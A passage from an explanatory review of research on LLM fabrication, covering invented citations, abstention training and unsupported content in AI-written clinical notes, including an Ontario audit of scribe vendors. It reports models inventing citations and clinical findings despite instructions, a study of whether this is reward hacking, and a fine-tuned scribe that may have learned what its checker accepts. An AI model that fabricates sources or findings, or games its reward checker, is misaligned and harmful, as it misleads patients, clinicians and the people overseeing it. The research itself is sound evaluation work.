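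Medical forms also need to distinguish "no" from "not documented". *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) used three prompts to extract 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries, recording each as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when Murin merged "no" and "not documented". The test had no reference answers, so it doesn't show which prompt was right, but it suggests that adding a "not documented" option isn't enough if the model can't apply it consistently.

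*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a legal test. Models read a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, then chose which of five holdings (legal rulings) the court was citing the case for, or answered "none of these". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six general models, with the answer format enforced, still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. GPT-5.5's perfect use of such an option in PhantomFill may therefore be weak evidence about forms where a wrong answer looks like a good match.

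The only evidence about training in this section comes from Demir, who also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on 10,000 correctly labeled items, including some where "none of these" was the right answer.

| Qwen 3 8B | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Fine-tuning made wrong citations more common, but the starting model had avoided them mainly by answering "none" to most questions. The fine-tuned model was much better at distinguishing questions where "none" was correct from those where it wasn't. Given one of each, it assigned "none" a higher probability on the question where it was correct 89% of the time, compared with 66% for the starting model. A law firm could reduce wrong citations by having the software abstain whenever that probability passes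 a fairly low threshold, but this would lead to more unnecessary checks.

Before applying Usman's rates to medical or legal work, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on real records in which experts have marked which fields the text supports. They would need to count needless "unknown" entries as well as fabrications, and report each type of field separately. They would also need to use the finished product's decoder and retry rules, since both can change the result. A hospital that uses a model adapted to medicine would need to test it alongside the model it was adapted from. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the material needed, 5,746 emergency notes that clinicians have already matched to a 132-item form, with "unknown" wherever a note gives no evidence.

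## Experiments that vary both the training and the instruction

A hospital that fine-tunes a model and tells it not to invent findings needs to know whether that instruction still works after the fine-tuning. To find out, it has to test both the starting model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the instruction.

Thakur and colleagues tested Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know". With its own prompt template, it abstained more often than its starting model did with the ordinary prompt. But the starting model also abstained more when they gave it the same template, so part of the apparent effect of training came from the prompt. These three measurements were enough to show this, even without a measurement of the trained model with the ordinary prompt.

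Even when an experiment tests both models with and without the prohibition, "weakening" can mean that the prohibition prevents fewer fabrications after fine-tuning, or that it prevents a smaller share of them. Suppose a prohibition lowers the starting model's fabrication rate from 10% to 2% and the fine-tuned model's from 40% to 16%. It prevents more fabrications in the fine-tuned model (24 percentage points instead of 8) but a smaller share of them (60% instead of 80%). The fine-tuned model's remaining 16% fabrication rate matters more to a patient than either comparison.

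### Fake citations before and after general training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the largest experiment that varies both the training and the instruction. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The training is general post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, not fine-tuning for one field. The models answered from memory, without a source record.

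Naboulsi used three open model families whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation, so that any citation offered would be fabricated. Each model answered every question with four prompts:

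- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with an instruction to admit uncertainty about a source "rather than guessing"
- the question with a request for a long, detailed answer, which didn't mention citations.

The instruction to admit uncertainty is the closest to a prohibition, although it also lets the model abstain. The rates below are shares of responses with at least one fabricated citation, averaged over the four prompts.

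| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76.3% of the final model's, so the base models' low rates don't mean that they were careful.

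The next table separates the prompts. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's totals for each model and prompt.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 15.8% | 39.5% |
| At least two citations | 2.5% | 68.9% |
| Admit uncertainty | about 2–3% | about 14% |
| Long answer | about 8% | 47.1% |

Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more often and the base models less often. Naboulsi estimates the gap between these two changes at 47.8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and questions. Length explains only part of the gap, since asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate much less than asking for citations did.

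Naboulsi later added three models, and the gap was still 41.5 points. One of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model, behaved like the post-trained models. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall seen in the original base models doesn't occur in every base model.

### Did the training weaken the instruction?

In the post-trained models, the instruction to admit uncertainty cut the fabrication rate from 39.5% to about 14%, slightly below the base models' rate without the instruction. This drop was larger than the base models' in percentage points but proportionally smaller, since roughly a third of fabrications remained in the post-trained models, compared with about a sixth in the base models.

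The answer also depends on the question. The first two columns below pool all twelve original models. The last two come from the coefficients of Naboulsi's statistical model and show how the instruction changed the odds of fabrication, which are the chance of fabricating divided by the chance of not fabricating. A factor of 0.5 means the instruction halved the odds.

| Type of question | Rate, question alone | Rate, with the instruction | Odds factor, base models | Odds factor, post-trained models |
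|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16.2% | 11.4% | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Rarely cited work | 29.4% | 8.2% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| No correct citation | 55.0% | 13.9% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

After post-training, the instruction reduced fabrication by a smaller factor for well-known works and for questions without a correct citation, but by a larger factor for rarely cited works. The factors for the base models are imprecise because they are based on few fabrications. In the post-trained models, the instruction helped least with well-known works, perhaps because a model that recognises the subject is less likely to treat the citation as uncertain. If clinical notes follow the same pattern, the instruction would help least with routine findings.

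These results don't show whether training weakens prohibitions in general. A base model has never learned to follow instructions reliably, so it is a poor baseline for the hospital's question, because a hospital usually starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it on narrower material. The instruction's effect also varied a lot between models, which is a reason to test it on the model a hospital plans to use.

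### Whether the citations are reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure used to train it while getting worse at what that measure is meant to track. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to invent them. Naboulsi predicted that if this happened, post-training would increase fabrication most for rarely cited works, which exist but which the model is unlikely to remember.

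Fabrication rose steeply for all three kinds of question, but not especially for questions about rarely cited works. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication for those works by 1.09 relative to well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21. With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated multiplier fell slightly below 1.

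Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would reward the behaviour. He trained a simple program to compare responses by the number and appearance of their citations, without checking that the works existed. The program rated the post-trained response higher in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so it was mostly rewarding quantity.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Plain instruction-following could explain the same results, because a model that obeys a request for two citations will invent them if it can't remember two. An experiment that varied only the instruction is consistent with this explanation. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked Claude Sonnet for five citations from a given range of years. The share they could match to real works fell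 from 38.1% to 11.9%, although almost every citation had a date in the right range.

The reward explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. Most of the rise in Naboulsi's experiment came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating example answers without any reward. This fits Schulman and Goldberg's description of models learning to guess, though the experiment didn't test what the examples contained.

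### Legal citations that nobody could check

Any overall rate from this experiment depends on how one counts citations that the checkers could neither confirm nor refute. These were 9.4% of legal citations, but only 0.1% of academic and 0.2% of medical ones. Legal citations also made up about 40% of the total, because the models cited more cases than papers when asked for sources.

The main analysis doesn't count unverifiable citations as fabricated, and it excludes responses whose citations are all unverifiable, so it may understate fabrication in law. When the prompt was only the question, 17.9% of legal responses contained a detected fabrication, compared with 38.7% of academic and 43.5% of medical ones. Across all legal citations, the fabricated share is 31.3% if all the unverifiable ones are real and 40.7% if they are all fake.

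Some legal citations marked as real may be wrong too. A language model with web search made most of the difficult decisions, but it had no access to the court database that the first automatic check used. For nearly half of the legal citations it checked, it ran only one search, and it marked 90% of those as real. One search can confirm that a case exists without confirming its volume and page number, but a citation that pairs a real case name with another case's reference should count as a fabrication.

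Naboulsi reran the analysis with every unverifiable citation counted as fabricated, and the main conclusions held. The comparisons between models and prompts are therefore more reliable than the fabrication rates. In a sample that only Naboulsi labelled, the checking process found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

### Training that makes an instruction useless

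*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* gives a clearer example of training that stops an instruction from working. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four models on mathematics problems, and added a sentence to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They compared two versions of each model, one trained only on solvable problems and one trained on a set with 10% unsolvable problems.

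The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in each of three tests when trained only on solvable problems, and 70–79% when trained on the mixed set. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, refusals rose from 2–9% to 85–99%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved on the mathematics tests.

The reward explains why the instruction lost its effect. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an error or an unjustified refusal earned 0. Although the sentence about "I don't know" was there throughout, guessing was therefore always the better choice on solvable problems, as it was in Kang and colleagues' experiment when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer.

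For an unsolvable problem, only a refusal earned the point. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unsolvable at $u$, and its chance of solving it otherwise at $p$. Refusing then earns more than answering if

$$u > p(1-u)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the model does better by refusing when $u$ exceeds one third. The mixed training set made the instruction worth following, but lowered accuracy on the solvable tests by up to 10 points. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* shows that the instruction's usefulness depends on the training. It does not show how much the instruction changed either model's behaviour, because every version included it.

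Fine-tuning on clinical notes could also train a model to disobey its instructions, if every prompt forbids adding facts but many of the doctors' notes contain facts missing from the transcript. The discharge summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues examined would have this effect if a developer simply added such a ban to the prompts.

### A system message learned by training

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) compared training a model's weights with training its system message. It used Vicuna and Orca, two 13-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date. Every version received a written instruction to answer "using only the provided context", so the experiment varied the training but kept the written instruction fixed.

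The training task was to pick names from a list of 100, such as the first five beginning with E, so a program could easily detect an invented name. Jones and colleagues tried two approaches. They either fine-tuned all the model's weights on this task, or kept the weights fixed and trained ten vectors added after the written system message. These vectors act like ten extra tokens in the prompt, because a model turns each token into a vector before processing it, but they can't be read as words.

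They also tried replacing half the training examples with ordinary questions about short passages, and penalised the model for changing its original answers to them. They then tested the models on web search results, meeting transcripts and 207 conversations between doctors and patients. The table gives the share of outputs in which GPT-4 found at least one unsupported statement.

| Training | Orca, clinical notes | Orca, three-task average | Vicuna, clinical notes | Vicuna, three-task average |
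|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.0% | 25.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| All weights, names only | 45.4% | 31.3% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights, names and passages | 47.0% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 44.8% | 23.6% | 83.1% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and passages | 28.6% | 18.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |

For Orca, training the system message reduced unsupported statements, while fine-tuning the weights increased them on average, despite the written instruction. For Vicuna, the two approaches did about equally well with passages included, but without them the trained system message made clinical notes much worse.

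The models may have learned accidental features of the names task. Correct answers in that task never contained a line break, and after training on names alone, line breaks became much rarer in the clinical notes, which needed four headed sections. Fine-tuning Vicuna's weights this way cut the number of supported medical terms in an average note from 17.6 to 0.2, so it had practically stopped writing usable notes. Orca's best version cut unsupported terms from 9.9 to 8.0 while keeping nearly all its supported ones (16.9, down from 17.2), so its improvement didn't come from writing less.

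No one seems to have replicated the experiment with current models. The experiment also has no version without the written instruction, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made that instruction less effective.

### Warnings inside the training text

Experiments on "negation neglect", which Ars Technica covered in May 2026, suggest that putting the prohibition into the training data instead of the prompt can backfire. Models fine-tuned on documents that labelled claims as false came to assert those claims, although corrections given in conversation worked.

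The usual training objective may explain this. Training on the sentence "It is false that the clinic stocks drug X" also makes the words "the clinic stocks drug X" more probable. The model can reduce its loss by learning that these words go together, without learning to recall the denial when asked about the clinic later. When the correction is given in a conversation, it is part of the input, so the model doesn't have to remember it.

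For clinical notes, it would be safer to train a model on examples that say "not mentioned" where the transcript has nothing than on a document warning that models often write "lungs clear" without evidence. Training on the warning would make the model more likely to write "lungs clear". This is an inference, since the negation experiments concern particular false claims and not a general rule against inventing facts.

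### Medical models under the same prohibition

No published experiment seems to have taken a model fine-tuned for medicine, science or law and the model it was fine-tuned from, given both the same source records with and without an instruction not to invent facts, and counted the fabrications. It is therefore unknown whether fine-tuning in these fields makes such an instruction less effective.

*InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models that already followed instructions on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from each of two domains. Success on IFEval, which Zhu and colleagues also used, fell by 11 points for rules about length, but by 55 points or more for rules about format, required openings or endings, and combinations of rules. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions, and the models had apparently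 learned to reply briefly whatever the prompt asked. The test didn't include a prohibition on inventing facts, but an instruction to write "NOT MENTIONED" in an empty section is also a rule about format and content, so this kind of training might make models less likely to follow it.

A fine-tuned model's activations may still differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general questions and, separately, on medical exam questions. After the general fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations, even if the researchers had trained the classifier on the starting model. Only 60 further training steps restored much of the model's lost tendency to abstain. Shen and colleagues had found that activations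 for real and invented subjects overlapped after fine-tuning, so the difference may survive only some kinds of training.

When Shi and colleagues tried to repair the medical model through its prompt, its score for recognising unanswerable questions fell on four of five tests, even though a prompt should in principle be able to use the signal where it survives. On questions with false premises, the score dropped from 58.5% to 32.3%. Restoring selected weights to their earlier values raised the score on all five tests, to 69.4% on the false-premise questions. Shi and colleagues report these scores only for the fine-tuned model, so the same prompt might have failed on the starting model too.

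*Med-HEAL* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave four models examples of earlier hallucinations and asked them to criticise their own answers about hospital discharge notes. Three general models improved significantly, but BioMistral, a medical model, did not. The researchers attribute this to its fine-tuning, because it often produced unrelated biomedical text instead of following the instruction, and to its limit of about 4,000 tokens, which a long discharge note can nearly fill. BioMistral inherited that limit from its starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Running the same prompts on Mistral would have helped to separate the two explanations, since a similar failure would point to the limit instead of the medical training.

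## Clinical notes written from a recorded consultation

An AI scribe turns the recording of a consultation into a transcript, and a language model then writes a note from the transcript. Doctors often write such notes in the SOAP format, whose four parts are subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The table uses this format for the telephone consultation about a cough.

| Part | What it records | What the transcript supports | A plausible addition |
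|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Three days of coughing | "Dry cough" |
| Objective | Examination findings, measurements, test results | Nothing | "Lungs clear" |
| Assessment | The doctor's interpretation, including any diagnosis | Nothing, unless the doctor named a cause | "Viral respiratory infection" |
| Plan | Treatment, tests and follow-up | Rest, fluids, ring back if worse | "Review in two weeks" |

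Models are prone to adding content to the assessment and the plan because doctors leave much of what belongs there unsaid. A doctor who thinks a cough is viral may only recommend rest, and the diagnosis then seems to follow from the symptoms and the advice. Plans are also full of routine phrases about monitoring and follow-up, which a model is likely to write whether or not anybody said them. An added "lungs clear" is an error if nobody listened to the chest, but researchers disagree about whether it is an error to add a diagnosis that is a sensible conclusion from what the patient said.

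Most of the experiments here vary the prompt or the steps a model goes through before it writes. Only one compares the same model before and after fine-tuning.

### What changed GPT-4's notes

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly on mock primary-care consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked every unsupported sentence in the note as a hallucination, and also marked relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

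| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors, average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages in the first row have different denominators, and the transcripts had far more sentences than the notes. Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues point out that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but the average note still had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

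The 1.47% doesn't describe any single system. It averages over prompts that worked badly and apparently also over 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. (The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, and fewer omissions.)

Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 added something new, 56 denied something relevant, 33 mixed up separate topics and 20 supplied a cause that nobody had given. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which contained about 40 of the 84 if the published percentages are shares of all 191 hallucinations. Only that reading gives whole numbers of sentences. Errors in the plan can do harm quickly because colleagues and patients act on it.

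Asgari and colleagues graded the harm using a method adapted from medical device certification. They rated how likely each kind of major error was, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), and how bad its consequences could be, on five levels. The lowest level covers a minor injury or inconvenience to one patient, the second-highest includes one patient's death, and the highest covers death or permanent incapacity for several. The two ratings together give a risk score, so a team can compare frequent but less harmful errors with rare but dangerous ones.

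The experiments then changed the prompt or the sequence of steps. The counts below are totals over 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules, with "unknown" for a missing status | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Adding style and heading rules to a JSON form | 4 → 3 (major and minor together) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

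None of these rows shows the effect of a prohibition. In the first row, both prompts banned additions and told GPT-4 to write "NOT MENTIONED" where there was nothing to report. The newer prompt differed in several other ways. It asked for important negative answers, such as the absence of fever, and no longer warned that every decision was "life or death".

The drop from four major hallucinations to one is also weak evidence of a difference between the prompts. If both produced major hallucinations at the same rate, five errors would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for the fall in omissions and for the harm from extracting facts first, which also raised minor hallucinations from 5 to 29.

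### Reasoning and lists of facts

Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, used a stricter prompt. It told models to use only what the conversation stated explicitly, and not to "infer, guess, add normal exam findings, invent diagnoses" or add treatment details. For any section the conversation didn't cover, they were to write "No information provided." Every model received this ban in every test, so the experiment can't measure the ban's effect. The experiment varied whether the model reasoned before writing and whether the prompt included an example conversation with its finished note.

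The test used 326 conversations, of which 250 were synthetic, 66 were role-played and 10 were mock consultations. Faisal averaged seven measures of how closely a note resembled a reference note. Given the conversation and the reference note, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 E4B also rated each note from 1 to 5. Gemma was one of the three models tested, so it rated its own notes as well as the others'. The table gives the scores for prompts with no example, first without reasoning and then with it.

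| Model | Similarity to the reference note | Rating by GPT-5.4 mini | Rating by Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

Reasoning clearly hurt GPT-5.4 and made little difference to the other two models, so the paper's title fits only one of the three. The size of GPT-5.4's drop depends on how the ratings are averaged. Faisal gave the three sets of conversations equal weight, so the ten mock consultations count for a third of the score, and GPT-5.4's rating on those fell from 4.1 to 2.5. If every note counts equally, GPT-5.4 mini's rating drops by about 0.40 instead of 0.82.

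None of these scores is a fabrication rate, since a note can score badly for leaving things out or for wording that differs from the reference. The judges were asked to list hallucinated claims, but Faisal reports only their overall ratings, so it isn't clear whether reasoning made GPT-5.4 break the ban more often.

Adding an example raised the similarity scores of all three models by 0.01 to 0.02 when they didn't reason. But GPT-5.4 mini rated all three slightly lower, and Gemma rated two higher and one lower, so the example probably taught the models the style of the reference notes without making their notes more accurate. The example helped GPT-5.4 more when it reasoned, raising its ratings by 0.3 and 0.5 points, but they were still lower than its ratings without reasoning.

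Listing facts first can work much better than it did for Asgari and colleagues. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) had models list the facts in Thai consultations, quote the words in the transcript that supported each fact, and rate its clinical importance before writing the note. On 50 consultations, this raised the share of statements that the transcript supported from 90.5% to 95.2% for GPT-5.4, and from 83.5% to 86.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the shares were 90.9% and 81.0%.

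The models are newer than GPT-4, which may explain the different result. It may also be because these models still had the transcript in their input when they wrote the note, along with the supporting words for each fact. A model that works only from its own list of facts can't correct one that it copied wrongly.

### Scribes fine-tuned on notes

Kalavantavanich and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on 300 real consultations. A separate model checked each statement in the note against the transcript, accepting paraphrases and medical terms but not inferences. It also counted how many facts from a reference list appeared in the note.

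| Version of Gemma | Prompt | Statements supported | Reference facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Standard | 84.7% | 38.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Standard | 75.1% | 46.6% |
| Starting model | List facts first | 87.0% | 44.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | List facts first | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | List facts first | 87.1% | 62.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the notes more complete but less reliable. With the standard prompt, the share of unsupported statements rose from about 15% to 25%. On a second set of 44 consultations from another clinic, it rose from 12% to 16%.

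The training notes can't have had quite the same flaw as the discharge summaries, whose writers knew things that the input left out, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the notes from the transcript alone and GPT-5.4 revised them. Perhaps the small model learned to write as fully as the larger models but not to keep to the transcript as they can. Goldberg's warning about training on a stronger model's answers would then apply to notes too, although it concerned questions answered from memory.

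The reinforcement learning rewarded supported statements, complete notes and accurate lists of facts. Given the same prompt, the trained model had almost the same share of supported statements as the starting model (87.1% versus 87.0%), but its notes included far more of the facts. That is a good result, since a longer note has more room for errors. But the same measures served as rewards and as test scores, so the model may partly have learned what the checker accepts. Kalavantavanich and colleagues had validated the checker against only one physician.

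### A ban on routine plan phrases

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, combined a fine-tuned model, a detailed prohibition and an automatic checker. Their prompt prohibited the model from adding routine phrases such as "follow-up in N weeks" and "continue to monitor" to the plan unless the conversation supported them. It also described plausible management language that nobody had discussed as "a fabrication, not a reasonable inference".

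They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 9,250 synthetic conversations with notes, and compared it with GPT-4.1 on 250 more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every note. To pass, a note needed at least 90% on factual accuracy, 90% of the important facts, a sufficient score for putting information in the right section, and no critical hallucination. If a note failed, the model received the objections and revised only the sections they concerned.

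| Model | Attempts allowed | Notes accepted | Critical hallucinations in all 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 1 | 26.8% | 26 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 3 | 75.2% | 13 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 5 | 83.2% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 98.4% | 1 |

GPT-4.1 passed 74.8% of the time with a single attempt. The checker therefore helped the small model most, removing about three quarters of its critical hallucinations. Gemma failed to get 62 of the 250 notes accepted in three attempts. After the system sent those 62 to GPT-4.1, 249 of the 250 notes were acceptable.

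Much of the rise in acceptance came from more complete notes more than from less fabrication. The share of important facts that Gemma's notes included rose from 83% to 95.7% over the five attempts, so the average first attempt was below the 90% threshold. Only 32.4% of the notes that came with the test conversations passed, mainly because the others left out too much.

Both models' prompts always included the ban, so its effect is unknown. The checker is more lenient than the ban. It skips general phrases like "monitor symptoms" and "educate the patient" when it extracts claims from the plan. It also excludes from its factual score any unsupported claims that it classes as reasonable assumptions or ordinary clinical reasoning, although a critical one still causes rejection.

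One accepted note from Gemma concludes that follow-up "will be scheduled to monitor recovery and ensure no recurrence". GPT-4.1's note on the same patient has no such line, but it records that patient education was provided. Both notes received a perfect factual score. Without the conversation, a reader can't tell whether anybody discussed follow-up or patient education, but the prompt restricts phrases like these and the checker tends not to flag them.

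Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the prompt's control over the format. The prompt asked for full section names such as "Subjective", but the fine-tuned model wrote "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250 notes, as in its training data. It also never wrote "Not documented", a phrase that GPT-4.1 used 3.44 times per note. When a prohibition relies on a fallback phrase, a model that doesn't use the phrase can only leave a gap or fill it with something else. Fatehi and colleagues didn't test Gemma without fine-tuning, so the starting model may not have used the phrase either, though the abbreviated headings are harder to attribute to the starting model.

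Some of the fabrication may also have come from the training notes. The 9,250 training notes came from the same collection as the test's 250 reference notes, in which the checker found ten critical claims that the conversations didn't support, including a medication nobody had mentioned.

### When is an inference a fabrication?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The studies differ not only in their models and tasks but also in their rules for what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, from the medical software company Augnito, scored the same notes under two rules to see how much the choice of rule affects the rate.

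The notes came from 100 real consultations in various specialties. A strict language-model judge counted any claim not explicitly stated in the transcript as a hallucination. By this standard, an average of 35.2% of the claims in a note were hallucinations. A second judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and medically reasonable inferences, and could look terms up in medical databases. Its rate was 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The paper concludes that strict matching mostly penalises sound clinical reasoning, and that models trained to avoid such penalties might write worse notes.

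The strict judge flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used its brand name, Zestril. No clinician would call these inventions. The second judge allowed such translations, but it also allowed conclusions that nobody had stated, so the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% doesn't show how many of the disputed claims were inferences. The checker that Kalavantavanich and colleagues used allows translation and rejects inference. That would have been a useful third rule to test here.

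The agreement with the human annotators is also less informative than it looks, because two judges can each object to about one claim in ten without objecting to the same claims.

One of the paper's sample notes, about a man with burning stomach pain, begins its objective section with "Alert, in no acute distress." The doctor pressed on the man's abdomen and described the findings aloud, but said nothing about alertness or distress, and the transcript contains no vital signs. The table scores the quoted sentence under several rules. The last two rows apply rules from researchers who never saw this note.

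| Rule | Verdict on "Alert, in no acute distress" |
|---|---|
| Strict judge | Hallucination, because nobody said it |
| Lenient judge, published verdict | Supported, as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs |
| Lenient judge, by its own written rule | Not supported, because the rule requires normal vital signs and the transcript has none |
| Faisal's prompt | Forbidden, as an added normal finding |
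| Fatehi and colleagues' factual score | Probably ignored, as a reasonable assumption |

The transcript supports four of the five sentences in the objective section, so the share of sentences containing a fabrication is 20% or 0%, depending on whether the rule counts the remaining one. That sentence may well be true, since the man was chatting with the doctor, but like "lungs clear" it records an observation that the doctor may never have made.

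If the prompt forbids inference, the strict rule is the right way to measure whether the model followed it. A hospital that bans added findings wants to know how often the model adds them anyway, and a judge that allows reasonable additions can't measure that. The sample note suggests considering a referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. The lenient judge accepts this as standard care, but the prompt from Fatehi and colleagues lists a referral "if needed" among the phrases the model must not add.

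A lenient judge will also miss many invented facts because it tests whether a claim is medically reasonable, and language models tend to invent plausible things. Better medical knowledge won't fix this. An invented normal finding is more likely than an invented cancer and passes more easily.

A note can also make the model's inference look like the doctor's. In the sample consultation, the doctor orders tests for a stomach infection and never names a diagnosis, but the note's assessment says "Peptic ulcer disease" (PUD), without "possible" or "likely". The next doctor will assume that a colleague reached this conclusion. The paper's example of an acceptable inference, "Likely PUD", is better because it at least shows the reader the doubt.

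Inference can still be useful in a scribe. A hospital could ask the model to list possible diagnoses separately, marked as suggestions for the doctor to accept or delete. Evaluators could then report three rates instead of one: claims that contradict the transcript, claims with no basis in it, and claims that follow from it only by medical inference. Readers who prefer the lenient rule could ignore the third rate.

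Some errors in the sample note don't depend on this dispute. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure implies that he smoked about a pack a day, which he never said. He also said the pain "sometimes" woke him, which became "frequently" in the note.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

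The experiments above used known prompts and, in most cases, known models, whereas hospitals and clinics usually buy a finished product. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen 20 approved suppliers of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then compared the resulting notes with the recordings.

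| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing from at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health details missing from both notes | 6 of 20 |

All 20 notes had at least one kind of error. Fabricated plan items included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had discussed. Other notes contained the phrase "no masses found" or listed anxiety, although neither came up in the recordings.

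These figures are shares of vendors, not of notes. If each of a vendor's two notes had the same independent chance of containing a fabrication, 9 vendors in 20 would correspond to about 26% of notes, since 1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45. That is a rough guide at best, because all the notes came from the same two consultations. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario warns that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes. The published results may therefore be better than a doctor would get.

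The audit doesn't show why the products failed, and it gives no details of their models, any fine-tuning or their prompts. A product that fabricated findings might have used a badly fine-tuned model, a prompt that asked for complete examinations, or a good prompt that the model didn't follow. Some of the wrong drug names may have come from the speech recognition rather than the language model. Kalavantavanich and colleagues found that all their models wrote less accurate and less complete notes from automatic transcripts than from human ones.

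Accuracy also counted for very little in the purchase. Bidders could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 for approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a company could score zero on accuracy, system security and bias controls and still reach 437 points. On average, the 20 approved vendors scored 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

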